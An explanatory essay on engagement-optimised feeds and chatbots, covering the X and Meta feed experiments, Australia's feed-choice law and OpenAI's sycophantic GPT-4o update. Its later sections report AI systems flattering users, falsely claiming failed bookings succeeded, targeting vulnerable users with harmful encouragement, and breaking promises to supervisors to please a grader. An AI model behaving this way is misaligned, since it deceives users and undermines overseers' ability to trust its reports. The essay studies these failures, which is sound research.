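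Researchers need human participants to find out whether recommendations change people. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, run on a purpose-built site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. An earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), describes three of the experiments in detail. Participants answered questions about their views on gun control or the minimum wage, and came back a week later to watch videos. After each video they chose the next from four suggestions, watching up to five in total. One version of the site mainly suggested videos with the same slant as the last one, and the other suggested an equal mix of both sides. Participants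 then answered questions about their views again.

The suggestions affected which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but had little effect on their political attitudes. Liu and colleagues had made the slanted version more one-sided than YouTube, so the weak effect can't be due to too small a change in the feed. The result rules out large, rapid changes in the average viewer's attitudes. It is much weaker evidence about slow change, because participants watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

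By a rough calculation, researchers who split 9,000 people evenly between two feeds and analysed them all together would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.06 standard deviations. They would almost certainly miss a shift of 0.01. Suppose one session a day causes a shift of 0.01, and a fixed share of the accumulated shift fades before the next session.

| Share that fades each day | Shift after a year of daily sessions (standard deviations) |
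| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.97 |

An experiment with one session can't distinguish an enormous shift of nearly a full standard deviation from a negligible one of 0.02, because it doesn't measure how long the effect lasts. Effects may also be concentrated in a small group of susceptible people and barely move the average. According to its 2023 version, the study doesn't address long-term exposure or such groups. Longer experiments on real platforms are more informative. One on X, published in *Nature* in 2026 and described in the next section, found that the ranked feed shifted some political views.

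None of these experiments tests the whole of Russell's claim. Liu and colleagues chose the slant of their feed, whereas Russell describes a system that discovers by trial and error what changes each person. They also measured opinions on policy, but someone could become a very predictable viewer of videos about guns without changing their mind about gun control.

A platform could test the claim directly by randomly giving some users a feed trained on the next click and others a feed trained on engagement over several months. It would then show both groups the same varied, unpersonalised selection of posts. If the second group's choices were narrower or easier to predict than the first group's, the long-horizon training would have changed what those people wanted. The platform should also ask both groups, before and after the experiment, what they would like to see, since a change in clicks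 alone wouldn't show whether they welcomed it.

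## Experiments that switch engagement ranking off

The main evidence for engagement ranking comes from experiments that remove it. People given chronological feeds usually spend less time on the platform, but it is harder to establish whether they are worse off or whether their political opinions change.

### The case for engagement ranking

Cunningham compares ranking by engagement to bestseller lists and music charts, which help people choose more efficiently than a random selection would. Ranked feeds also improve retention, the measure company leaders care about most. In experiments, they typically raise daily active users by 1 to 9 per cent and time spent by 10 to 99 per cent over the long term. The effect on a whole platform should be larger, because each person who keeps coming back gives others a reason to return.

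Some tricks that increase engagement reduce retention. Facebook demotes headlines that withhold information and links to pages full of advertisements, although people click on them. Cunningham writes that, in most cases, experiments confirmed that demoting them brought more people back. The defence of engagement ranking therefore doesn't depend on assuming that every click is a considered choice. People can stop opening an app at any time, and fewer of them stop when engagement determines the order of the posts. A critic's low opinion of what people watch isn't enough evidence that those people are mistaken about their own interests.

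The public evidence is stronger for time spent than for return visits. In a Facebook test in 2018, people whose feeds were no longer ranked by engagement spent 3 per cent less time on the site after ten days, and the loss was growing roughly linearly. At that rate it would have reached 27 per cent after 90 days and averaged about 13 per cent over that period. That average is close to what Meta found in 2020, when three months of chronological feeds cut time spent by an average of 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. A ten-day test would evidently miss most of the effect. Neither experiment reported daily active users, so outsiders have little way to check Cunningham's figures for them.

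Adam Mosseri, who ran Facebook's News Feed in 2018 and now runs Instagram, defended ranking in September 2026, when Australia proposed letting people turn it off. He called a chronological feed "much worse" (Schoon, 2026, *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'*). He said that without ranking, engagement can fall by as much as 50 per cent, satisfaction scores drop sharply, and posts from companies, brands and publishers overwhelm the feed (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*).

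Constantin objects that the law's supporters want less engagement, since they regard time on the platform as the harm. That is a fair reply to the first of Mosseri's claims but not to the second, because a fall in satisfaction is bad whatever one thinks of engagement. Constantin gives no figure for the fall and doesn't say how long after the change Instagram asked people about their satisfaction. Someone who has just lost the ranked feed still follows accounts whose posts the ranking used to hide, and might be happier after a month of unfollowing them.

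### Three months without ranking on Facebook and Instagram

Meta and outside academics ran the 2020 experiment together during the US presidential election, and Guess and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2023. The chronological feed cut the time users spent and raised the share of political posts by 15 per cent on Facebook and 5 per cent on Instagram. The share of political news on Facebook rose by 40 per cent. The researchers detected no change in polarisation or political attitudes.

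The change in what people saw was smaller than the change in these shares. If the number of posts people saw on Facebook fell in proportion to the time they spent there, they saw about 8 per cent fewer political posts in total (0.80 × 1.15 = 0.92) and about 12 per cent more political news.

Ranking doesn't always reduce the share of political content, either. Removing it appeared to lower that share in the 2018 test. Facebook then stopped boosting political posts likely to spread through chains of reshares, which may explain part of the difference between that test and later results.

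The result shows only that three months without ranking didn't undo whatever years of ranking had done. It doesn't show that ranking had no effect on politics, as many people concluded. To find out what ranking does when it starts, researchers needed people whose feeds weren't already ranked.

### Switching ranking on

X lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in the summer of 2023 with American users who said they used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it, so they didn't need X's cooperation. The experiment lasted seven weeks on average, and 4,965 people completed it.

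Before the experiment began, 3,759 participants (76 per cent) used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 1,206 (24 per cent) used the chronological one. Within each group, the researchers compared people who switched to the other feed with people who stayed, so they could test the effects of turning ranking on and turning it off separately.

| Effect in standard deviations | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
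| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All questions on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dissatisfaction with life | +0.03 | +0.01 |

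Switching ranking on had a statistically significant effect on the first five measures, while switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. Of the people who switched to ranking, 25 per cent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

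About 15 per cent of participants said they hadn't used their assigned feed most of the time. The researchers still counted them in their assigned groups, which if anything makes the effects look smaller. The shift seems to have happened mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

Sample size is unlikely to explain why switching ranking off showed no effect, because that comparison had three times as many people as the one for switching it on. A calculation from the published P value rules out a shift to the left of more than about 0.03 standard deviations on the combined questions, whereas a full reversal would have been 0.12.

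The previous section discussed Russell's claim that recommenders change people because doing so increases engagement. Here the ranked feed changed people's opinions, and they used X more. But the experiment can't show whether the changed opinions caused any of the extra use. People may just have found the ranked feed more entertaining, since it contained more posts from entertainment accounts.

### How followed accounts carry the effect forward

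Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people started following while the ranking was on. For example, a man who follows mostly journalists and football writers might switch from the chronological feed to For You, see a post by a conservative activist he has never heard of, like it and follow the activist. If he later returns to the chronological feed, he will stop seeing posts from accounts he doesn't follow, but he will still see the activist's posts.

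The participants' follow lists fit this account. People who switched ranking on followed more conservative accounts, especially conservative activists, while switching it off made no significant difference to whom people followed. If the people who switched ranking on had returned to a chronological feed at the end, posts by conservative accounts would have made up 9 percentage points more of it, equivalent to a rise from 15 to 24 per cent.

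By comparison, ranking raised the share of conservative posts by only about 3 points when the researchers looked at each person's two feeds side by side. The 9-point figure is based on accounts and the 3-point figure on posts, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a feed may influence people mainly by changing whom they follow. The 9-point estimate is rough, with a confidence interval from 2.6 to 15.5, because only 599 people ran the browser extension that recorded feeds at the end. The groups showed no such difference before the experiment, which supports the estimate.

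The asymmetry could also arise because the two experiments involved different people. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have a college degree, and more interested in news. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics didn't change the results. But choosing the chronological feed takes some effort, and people who want more control over what they see may also react differently when they lose it.

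Ranking was X's default, so many of the people on the chronological feed had probably used For You before rejecting it. If a period of ranking has a lasting effect on whom people follow, some of these users should already have been affected before the experiment. The experiment therefore measures the effect of returning to ranking at least as much as the effect of using it for the first time. The effect of first use could be larger than 0.12 if the earlier period had already produced part of it, or smaller if X's ranking in 2023 influenced users more strongly than the version they had used before.

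### Why Meta's result could differ

In both the Meta and X experiments, switching engagement ranking off did not change political attitudes. Switching it on did change attitudes on X, but only about policy and current events. The Meta experiment had no group that switched ranking on, so it couldn't have detected this effect. Neither experiment changed polarisation.

Experiments that take people off a platform also fit the explanation. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In another, leaving during the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Trump, though the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. People who leave a platform lose both the ranking and the accounts they follow, while people who only switch off the ranking still see those accounts.

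The platforms also differ. X's ranking in 2023 gave conservative posts a larger share of the political posts shown to Democrats, Republicans and independents, so any persuasion would push average opinion in one direction. A ranking that amplified both sides might leave the average unchanged. No one has published a comparable experiment that switches ranking on at Facebook or Instagram, so Meta's ranking may have had little effect on opinion in either direction. The X result is also three years old, and X has since rebuilt its ranking.

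### Does staying mean valuing?

People who switched to X's ranked feed used the site more than those who didn't, but they weren't more satisfied with their lives. The estimate rules out an improvement of more than about 0.04 standard deviations. The extra use is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a benefit. Still, the result isn't very damaging for the platforms, since replacing a mediocre newspaper with a good one might not raise life satisfaction by that much either. Milli's audit, which asked about individual posts, found that people wanted Twitter's ranked posts only slightly more than the newest ones.

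In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46 per cent of Americans asked about feeds in general preferred chronological ones and 26 per cent preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users of social media, 38 per cent preferred chronological feeds and 44 per cent algorithmic ones. The poll doesn't show whether these people use social media heavily because ranking suits them or prefer ranking because they have grown used to it.

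The split shows why a platform's metrics and a poll can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose the heaviest users are a fifth of the people polled and account for 60 per cent of all time spent. Among everyone else, about 48 per cent must then favour chronological feeds and 21.5 per cent algorithmic ones. Weighting each person's answer by their time spent would shrink the lead for chronological feeds from 20 points to 7. An A/B test scored on total time gives heavy users this extra influence automatically. Daily active users are a fairer count, since someone who opens the app for a minute counts as much as someone who stays all evening, but people who open it once a week still count for less than those who open it every day.

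In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while other students kept theirs. The average answer was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, which would usually be taken as what the apps were worth to them. But the students would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. Many were using the apps partly to avoid being left out.

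This weakens the inference that people who use a platform are glad it exists. But it doesn't explain why ranked feeds do better in an A/B test, because people in both groups still have friends on the platform and would miss out by leaving. Something else about the ranked feed must keep people using it.

The trap matters for the network effects that Cunningham counts in favour of ranking. If ranking brings more people back each day, everyone else has more reason to be there. That is a further benefit on a platform whose users enjoy one another's company, but if many of them would pay to be rid of the platform, the same increase in daily users makes it harder to leave and the retention figures look even better.

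### What the comparison can't settle

A chronological feed is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to switch feeds on an existing app. It is also useful for measuring what the present ranking adds, because it uses no predictions. But it is a poor proxy for every other way of ordering posts, and if engagement ranking outperforms it, that doesn't show that engagement is the right thing to predict.

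Newest-first order favours whoever posts most. If a woman follows 50 friends who each post once a week and five companies that each post ten times a day, she gets about 7 posts a day from friends and 50 from companies. Companies then fill 88 per cent of her feed. This is Mosseri's complaint, and the X experiment supports it for publishers. News organisations supplied 27 per cent of the posts in chronological feeds and 11 per cent in ranked ones. Some readers would count the larger share of news as an advantage of the chronological feed.

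Simple rules can solve the problem without predicting engagement. If the woman's app showed at most one post a day from each account, she would still get all 7 posts from friends but only 5 from companies, whose share would fall to 42 per cent. A platform could also show friends' posts first. When a platform tests pure newest-first order, its losses therefore come from dropping both predicted engagement and simple rules that it could have kept. The 2018 Facebook test was fairer because it kept the rules for variety and for demoting harmful posts. Time spent still fell, so those rules don't account for the whole advantage of ranking.

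Constantin points out that companies post so often partly because ranked feeds rewarded them for it. An experiment on a small share of users doesn't change how often companies post. If a whole platform changed its ranking, companies might post less, or they might post more to stay at the top of a newest-first feed. Neither the 2018 nor the 2020 experiment could measure this, for the same reason that Facebook's tests couldn't predict how political parties would respond when its ranking gave points for comments.

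### Australia's new law

Australia plans to let social media users choose their default feed. The government published a draft law for the scheme, called "My Feed, My Way", on 8 September 2026. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My Feed, My Way* (2026), platforms will have to notify new and existing users that they can either keep personalised recommendations or see the friends and creators they follow. The scheme is for people over 16, because Australia already bars younger people from social media.

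Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, gave much the same reason for the opt-out plan as critics of engagement ranking. She said in a speech that platforms had optimised their feeds "for engagement and for attachment, not for well-being" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback*). Some critics thought the plan too timid. Most experts would have preferred people to have to opt in to recommendations, according to *Australia unveils landmark Bill* (Pearlman, 2026).

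Parliament passed the bill on 25 November, after the government agreed with the Greens to let people sue platforms for harm. The opposition said the bill left its concepts of harm undefined and threatened free expression, as Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) adds that companies have a 12-month transition, and that a breach of the wider duty of care could cost them up to A$109.2 million or 5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The government is still consulting on the rules for which services must offer the choice and how the controls must work, so the vote alone did not bring the requirement into effect.

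Letting people keep their chosen feed as the default could matter more than it seems. Many apps already have a tab for followed accounts, but some return people to recommendations at the next visit. In the X experiment, 76 per cent of users were on the ranked feed, but it was also the default, so that figure is weak evidence of how many would have chosen it.

Australians who opt out after years of ranking will keep their existing follow lists. If the X results are a guide, their political views won't change much in the first few months. Opting out may have more effect on new users, who have yet to decide whom to follow, but neither the Meta nor the X experiment tested them.

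The law may not give users a chronological feed. According to GeekRadar, the scheme determines which accounts supply the posts but not the order in which they appear. Unless the rules forbid it, a platform could take posts from followed accounts and rank them by predicted engagement. That would answer Mosseri's complaint by keeping strangers out of the feed and stopping brands from flooding it. But the platform would still learn from every like and reply, and it would put a friend's angriest post first if that post was the most likely to get a reply.

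## ChatGPT: an update trained partly on thumbs-up ratings

Like feeds, chatbots can learn from users' likes. People who use ChatGPT can rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and in April 2025 its maker, OpenAI, released an update that it had trained partly on those ratings. The updated chatbot was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Users had liked it in live tests before the release, but OpenAI withdrew it within days.

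### How the ratings entered the reward

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default language model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such updates. Engineers take a model that can already predict text and train it to imitate good answers. They then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight on each signal shapes the model's behaviour, much as a feed's weights shape its ranking.

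In an April update to ChatGPT, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI later thought that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when a user mockingly asked the new version whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential". Invented numbers show how two changes that are harmless separately can together favour such an answer. Suppose the main reward is 0.8 for a frank answer and 0.6 for a flattering one. The first change adds 0.25 times the chance of a thumbs-up, which is 0.3 for the frank answer and 0.9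 for the flattering one. The second makes the main reward less discerning, so that it gives the flattering answer 0.7. The frank answer still scores higher under either change alone, but under both the flattering answer scores 0.925 and the frank one 0.875.

| Reward | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main reward only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Thumbs-up added | 0.875 | 0.825 |
| Main reward less discerning | 0.80 | 0.70 |
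| Both changes | 0.875 | 0.925 |

An engineer who tested each change separately would see the frank answer win every time. OpenAI hasn't published the weights it actually used. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### The tests before release

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times, report that engineers made many versions of the update. The engineers then ran an A/B test, giving some users the few versions that scored best for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

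The offline evaluations, in which OpenAI runs a model on fixed sets of questions, also generally looked good. None of the ones OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though the company's guidelines discouraged it and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

The doubts came from employees who try each new model by talking to it, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of them said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says they were more concerned about its tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. On either account, OpenAI gave its good metrics more weight than some employees' impressions.

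OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Complaints began at once, and by Sunday the company had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test was a weak check partly because OpenAI had just trained the model to get more thumbs-up ratings, which were one of the measures used to score the test. But HH also did better on daily return, a different and usually more useful measure. OpenAI doesn't explain why the test users liked a model that others then complained about. People may enjoy praise until they find out that everyone is getting it, and the test users saw only their own conversations. Or the complaints may have come from a vocal minority while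 most people went on enjoying the flattery, in which case a larger A/B test would only have strengthened the argument for releasing the model.

The rollback did not remove the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. The company kept that version because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT requested millions of times a day.

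Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The HH update was the default for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases. The list also can't show how many of them a less agreeable chatbot would have prevented.

### Choosing a post and writing an answer

A feed can only choose among posts that somebody has written. If nobody has praised a user's business plan, the feed can't show that user any praise for it, however heavily it weights likes. A chatbot can write the praise on request and adapt it to what the user has just said, so training for approval selects from everything the model could write.

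Training also changes which answers the model offers next time. Suppose a model flatters in 1 per cent of its answers. Engineers sample four answers to each prompt, keep a flattering one if there is one, and train the model to write like the answers they kept. At least one of the four answers will be flattering for 3.9 per cent of prompts. If the model learns to match that rate exactly, the next three rounds raise it to 15, 47 and 92 per cent. A feed that picked from four posts in the same way would stay at 3.9 per cent unless authors noticed and began to write more flattery. Facebook's publishers did respond this way, but each had to work out what the ranking rewarded and decide whether to supply it.

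Real training is gentler, because engineers usually penalise a model for moving far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of such training, which is

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here π is the probability of answer *y* to prompt *x*, *r* is the reward, and *β* is how strongly training optimises for reward. If every flattering answer earns Δ more reward than every frank one, training multiplies the odds of flattery by *e*^(*β*Δ). A model that flatters 10 per cent of the time before training will do so 45 per cent of the time afterwards if *β*Δ is 2, and 86 per cent if it is 4. If *β*Δ is −2, flattery falls to 1.5 per cent. Stronger training therefore increases flattery only when the reward favours it.

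To find out how often this happens, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The responses that agreed had a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring response from a larger number of responses led to more agreement, while on the rest it led to less.

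### A chatbot that kept saying goodbye

Meta, unlike OpenAI, has published a live comparison of different weights on user approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the signal is the heart emoji that people can attach to messages from the Meta AI chatbot, which they do for about one message in 1,000. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts and used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They cite recommender systems, including ByteDance's Monolith, as their inspiration.

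| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts in the live test | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart to the last message of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily optimised version sometimes kept saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished. HH tended to prolong conversations instead, so optimising for different measures of approval can produce different bad habits.

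The goodbyes can't explain much of the 28 per cent rise in hearts. Even if adding "bye" doubled a message's chance of a heart, the extra goodbyes would have raised the total by only about 2 per cent. Han and colleagues found that the main change was a more cheerful tone, and that hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Removing an obvious trick like the goodbyes would therefore leave most of the effect in place.

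### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had examined a more extreme version of the problem before OpenAI's update. Two of them, Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan, had also worked on the penalty for preference shifts described earlier. The team repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. There were four settings:

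- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed, users who couldn't see the error gave worse ratings if the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- Users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and rated later messages more highly if they went ahead and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead.
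- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

The third setting resembles the recommenders that changed their users to get more clicks later, but the reward came within the same short conversation.

The researchers repeated the therapy experiment with mixed populations, because not everyone rewards a therapist for encouraging drug use. Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving the rest appropriate advice. The descriptions hinted that the 2 per cent were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without such hints.

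This could easily look like an improvement in an A/B test. Suppose that 98 per cent of users give good advice a thumbs-up 70 per cent of the time, while the other 2 per cent give good advice a thumbs-up 20 per cent of the time and encouragement a thumbs-up 90 per cent of the time. A model that learns to identify the second group and encourage them raises the average thumbs-up rate from 69 to 70.4 per cent. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, so 2 per cent would be 10 million people. The 2 per cent figure is the researchers' assumption, not an estimate of how many real users are like this.

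Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but not reliably. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

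Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the damage. When only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful behaviour, the trained model scored the same as the original, presumably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered it. Another language model could spot the more blatant cases, but only when the researchers gave it conversations like those used in training.

The experiments involved no real people, and the researchers chose the feedback that rewarded harm. They say the setting about trying something harmful for the first time is unrealistic. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour, but they are still small compared with the models behind ChatGPT.

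### How much do ratings explain?

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises tests of 11 models on moral conflicts between people. In 48 per cent of cases the models supported whichever side the user took. Recent evidence that ratings cause this behaviour is weaker than one might expect.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between chatbot answers. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, the winning answer was more validating than the loser in 28 per cent of comparisons, less validating in 20 per cent, and equally validating in the rest. The gap was similar in the second collection and almost nil in the third, and much of it came from people preferring answers that agreed with them when they were right.

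One exception matters for a chatbot people use for personal advice. When Arena users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships, the more validating answer won more often by 23 percentage points. This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people who rate answers to their own questions reward agreement more than independent raters do. In the third collection, whose raters came from five countries, the more validating answer lost slightly more often on such claims.

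Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter. I would put it less strongly, because they trained no model on these choices, and a small preference can have a large effect if training optimises for it strongly enough.

Giving a model information about the user can also increase sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The rise was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. This fits OpenAI's remark that memory sometimes made ChatGPT's sycophancy worse. Replacing human raters with an AI judge may not solve the problem either. When the researchers asked a language model to write marking criteria for "supportiveness", the criteria rewarded answers that validated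 the user's views.

### Pleasing the grader

Much of the training of recent models uses automated graders instead of human ratings, for example to score a model's code by running tests on it. A model may then learn to do whatever the grader rewards instead of what users or developers want, and its behaviour won't show which it has learned as long as the two coincide.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy was then given a task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by breaking that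 promise.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, before any safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

They also tested trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. As training progressed, the model sided more often with the grader, both against users and against OpenAI's leaders. Its choices between users and leaders changed much less, which suggests that later versions weren't simply better at absorbing the documents. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The versions tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released.

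Pleasing a grader is different from flattering a user, since a model that does the first may disregard the user entirely. But it makes sycophancy harder to fix, because a test for sycophancy is also a grader, and a model that recognises the test could answer frankly during it and flatter users afterwards. Højmark and colleagues didn't test for that.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations. Under these rules, the testers' doubts about HH could have stopped its release.

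OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it didn't promise to stop training on user ratings. Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure than a thumbs-up, and asking people directly may not help much. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

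In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold. That October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI looks at whether people return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful to them, a spokeswoman said, but people had also returned more often to HH.

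## Feeds ranked by stated values instead of engagement

The feeds and chatbots described so far learned mainly from people's behaviour, but a feed can also start from what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated one by asking Twitter users about individual posts. Users can only answer for posts they have read, so a platform would have to predict their answers for other posts, as YouTube does with its surveys. If people instead say which values matter to them in general, software can look for those values in posts they haven't seen.

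### A slider for each value

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a feed of this kind from posts on X. They used Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, as Epstein's team did in its audit. OpenAI's GPT-4o model reads each post, including any pictures, and rates how strongly it supports each value, from 0 to 6. The user has a slider for each value, which runs from −1 (show me less of this) to 1 (show me more). The score of post *i* is

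$$\text{score}(i)=\sum_{k=1}^{19} w_k\,v_{ik}$$

where *w* is the user's weight on value *k* and *v* is the post's rating for that value. The posts with the highest scores come first, and tied posts stay in X's order.

This is the same kind of weighted sum that ranks posts on X, but it contains no prediction about the user. Two people with the same slider settings would get the same score for a post, however differently they behave. Behaviour still affects which posts get scored, because the researchers took them from For You, where X had already selected them for engagement.

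Suppose GPT-4o gave these ratings to the puppy picture and the remark that anyone who keeps a dog in a flat is cruel:

| Value | Puppy picture | Remark about dogs in flats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caring | 3 | 4 |
| Pleasure | 5 | 0 |
| Tolerance | 0 | 0 |

A user who sets caring to 1 and pleasure to 0.5 sees the puppy first, by 5.5 to 4. A user who sets only caring sees the remark first, because it expresses concern for dogs. Also setting tolerance to 1 wouldn't change that order, because the scale gives a 0 both to posts unrelated to a value and to posts that contradict it, so the remark loses no points for being intolerant. If the scale ran below zero and the remark got −4 for tolerance, its score would fall to 0 and the puppy would come first.

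### Could people recognise their own feeds?

In the first experiment, 141 American users of X answered a 57-question survey about their values. The researchers then gave one of each person's top values a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0, and ranked about 270 posts from that person's feed. They showed each person the top 20 next to X's top 20, without labels, and asked which feed contained more of the value. Each person made this comparison for four different values.

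People chose correctly in 76 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The rate was 90 per cent for caring, 62 per cent for the freedom to choose one's own actions, and 47 per cent for not upsetting other people.

In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves and watched the feed change as they moved them. The researchers randomly assigned them to move at most one, two, three, four or five sliders, or as many of the 19 as they liked. People who moved one slider later picked out their own feed 73 per cent of the time. The figure was about 62 per cent for those who moved two, and it changed little for those who moved more.

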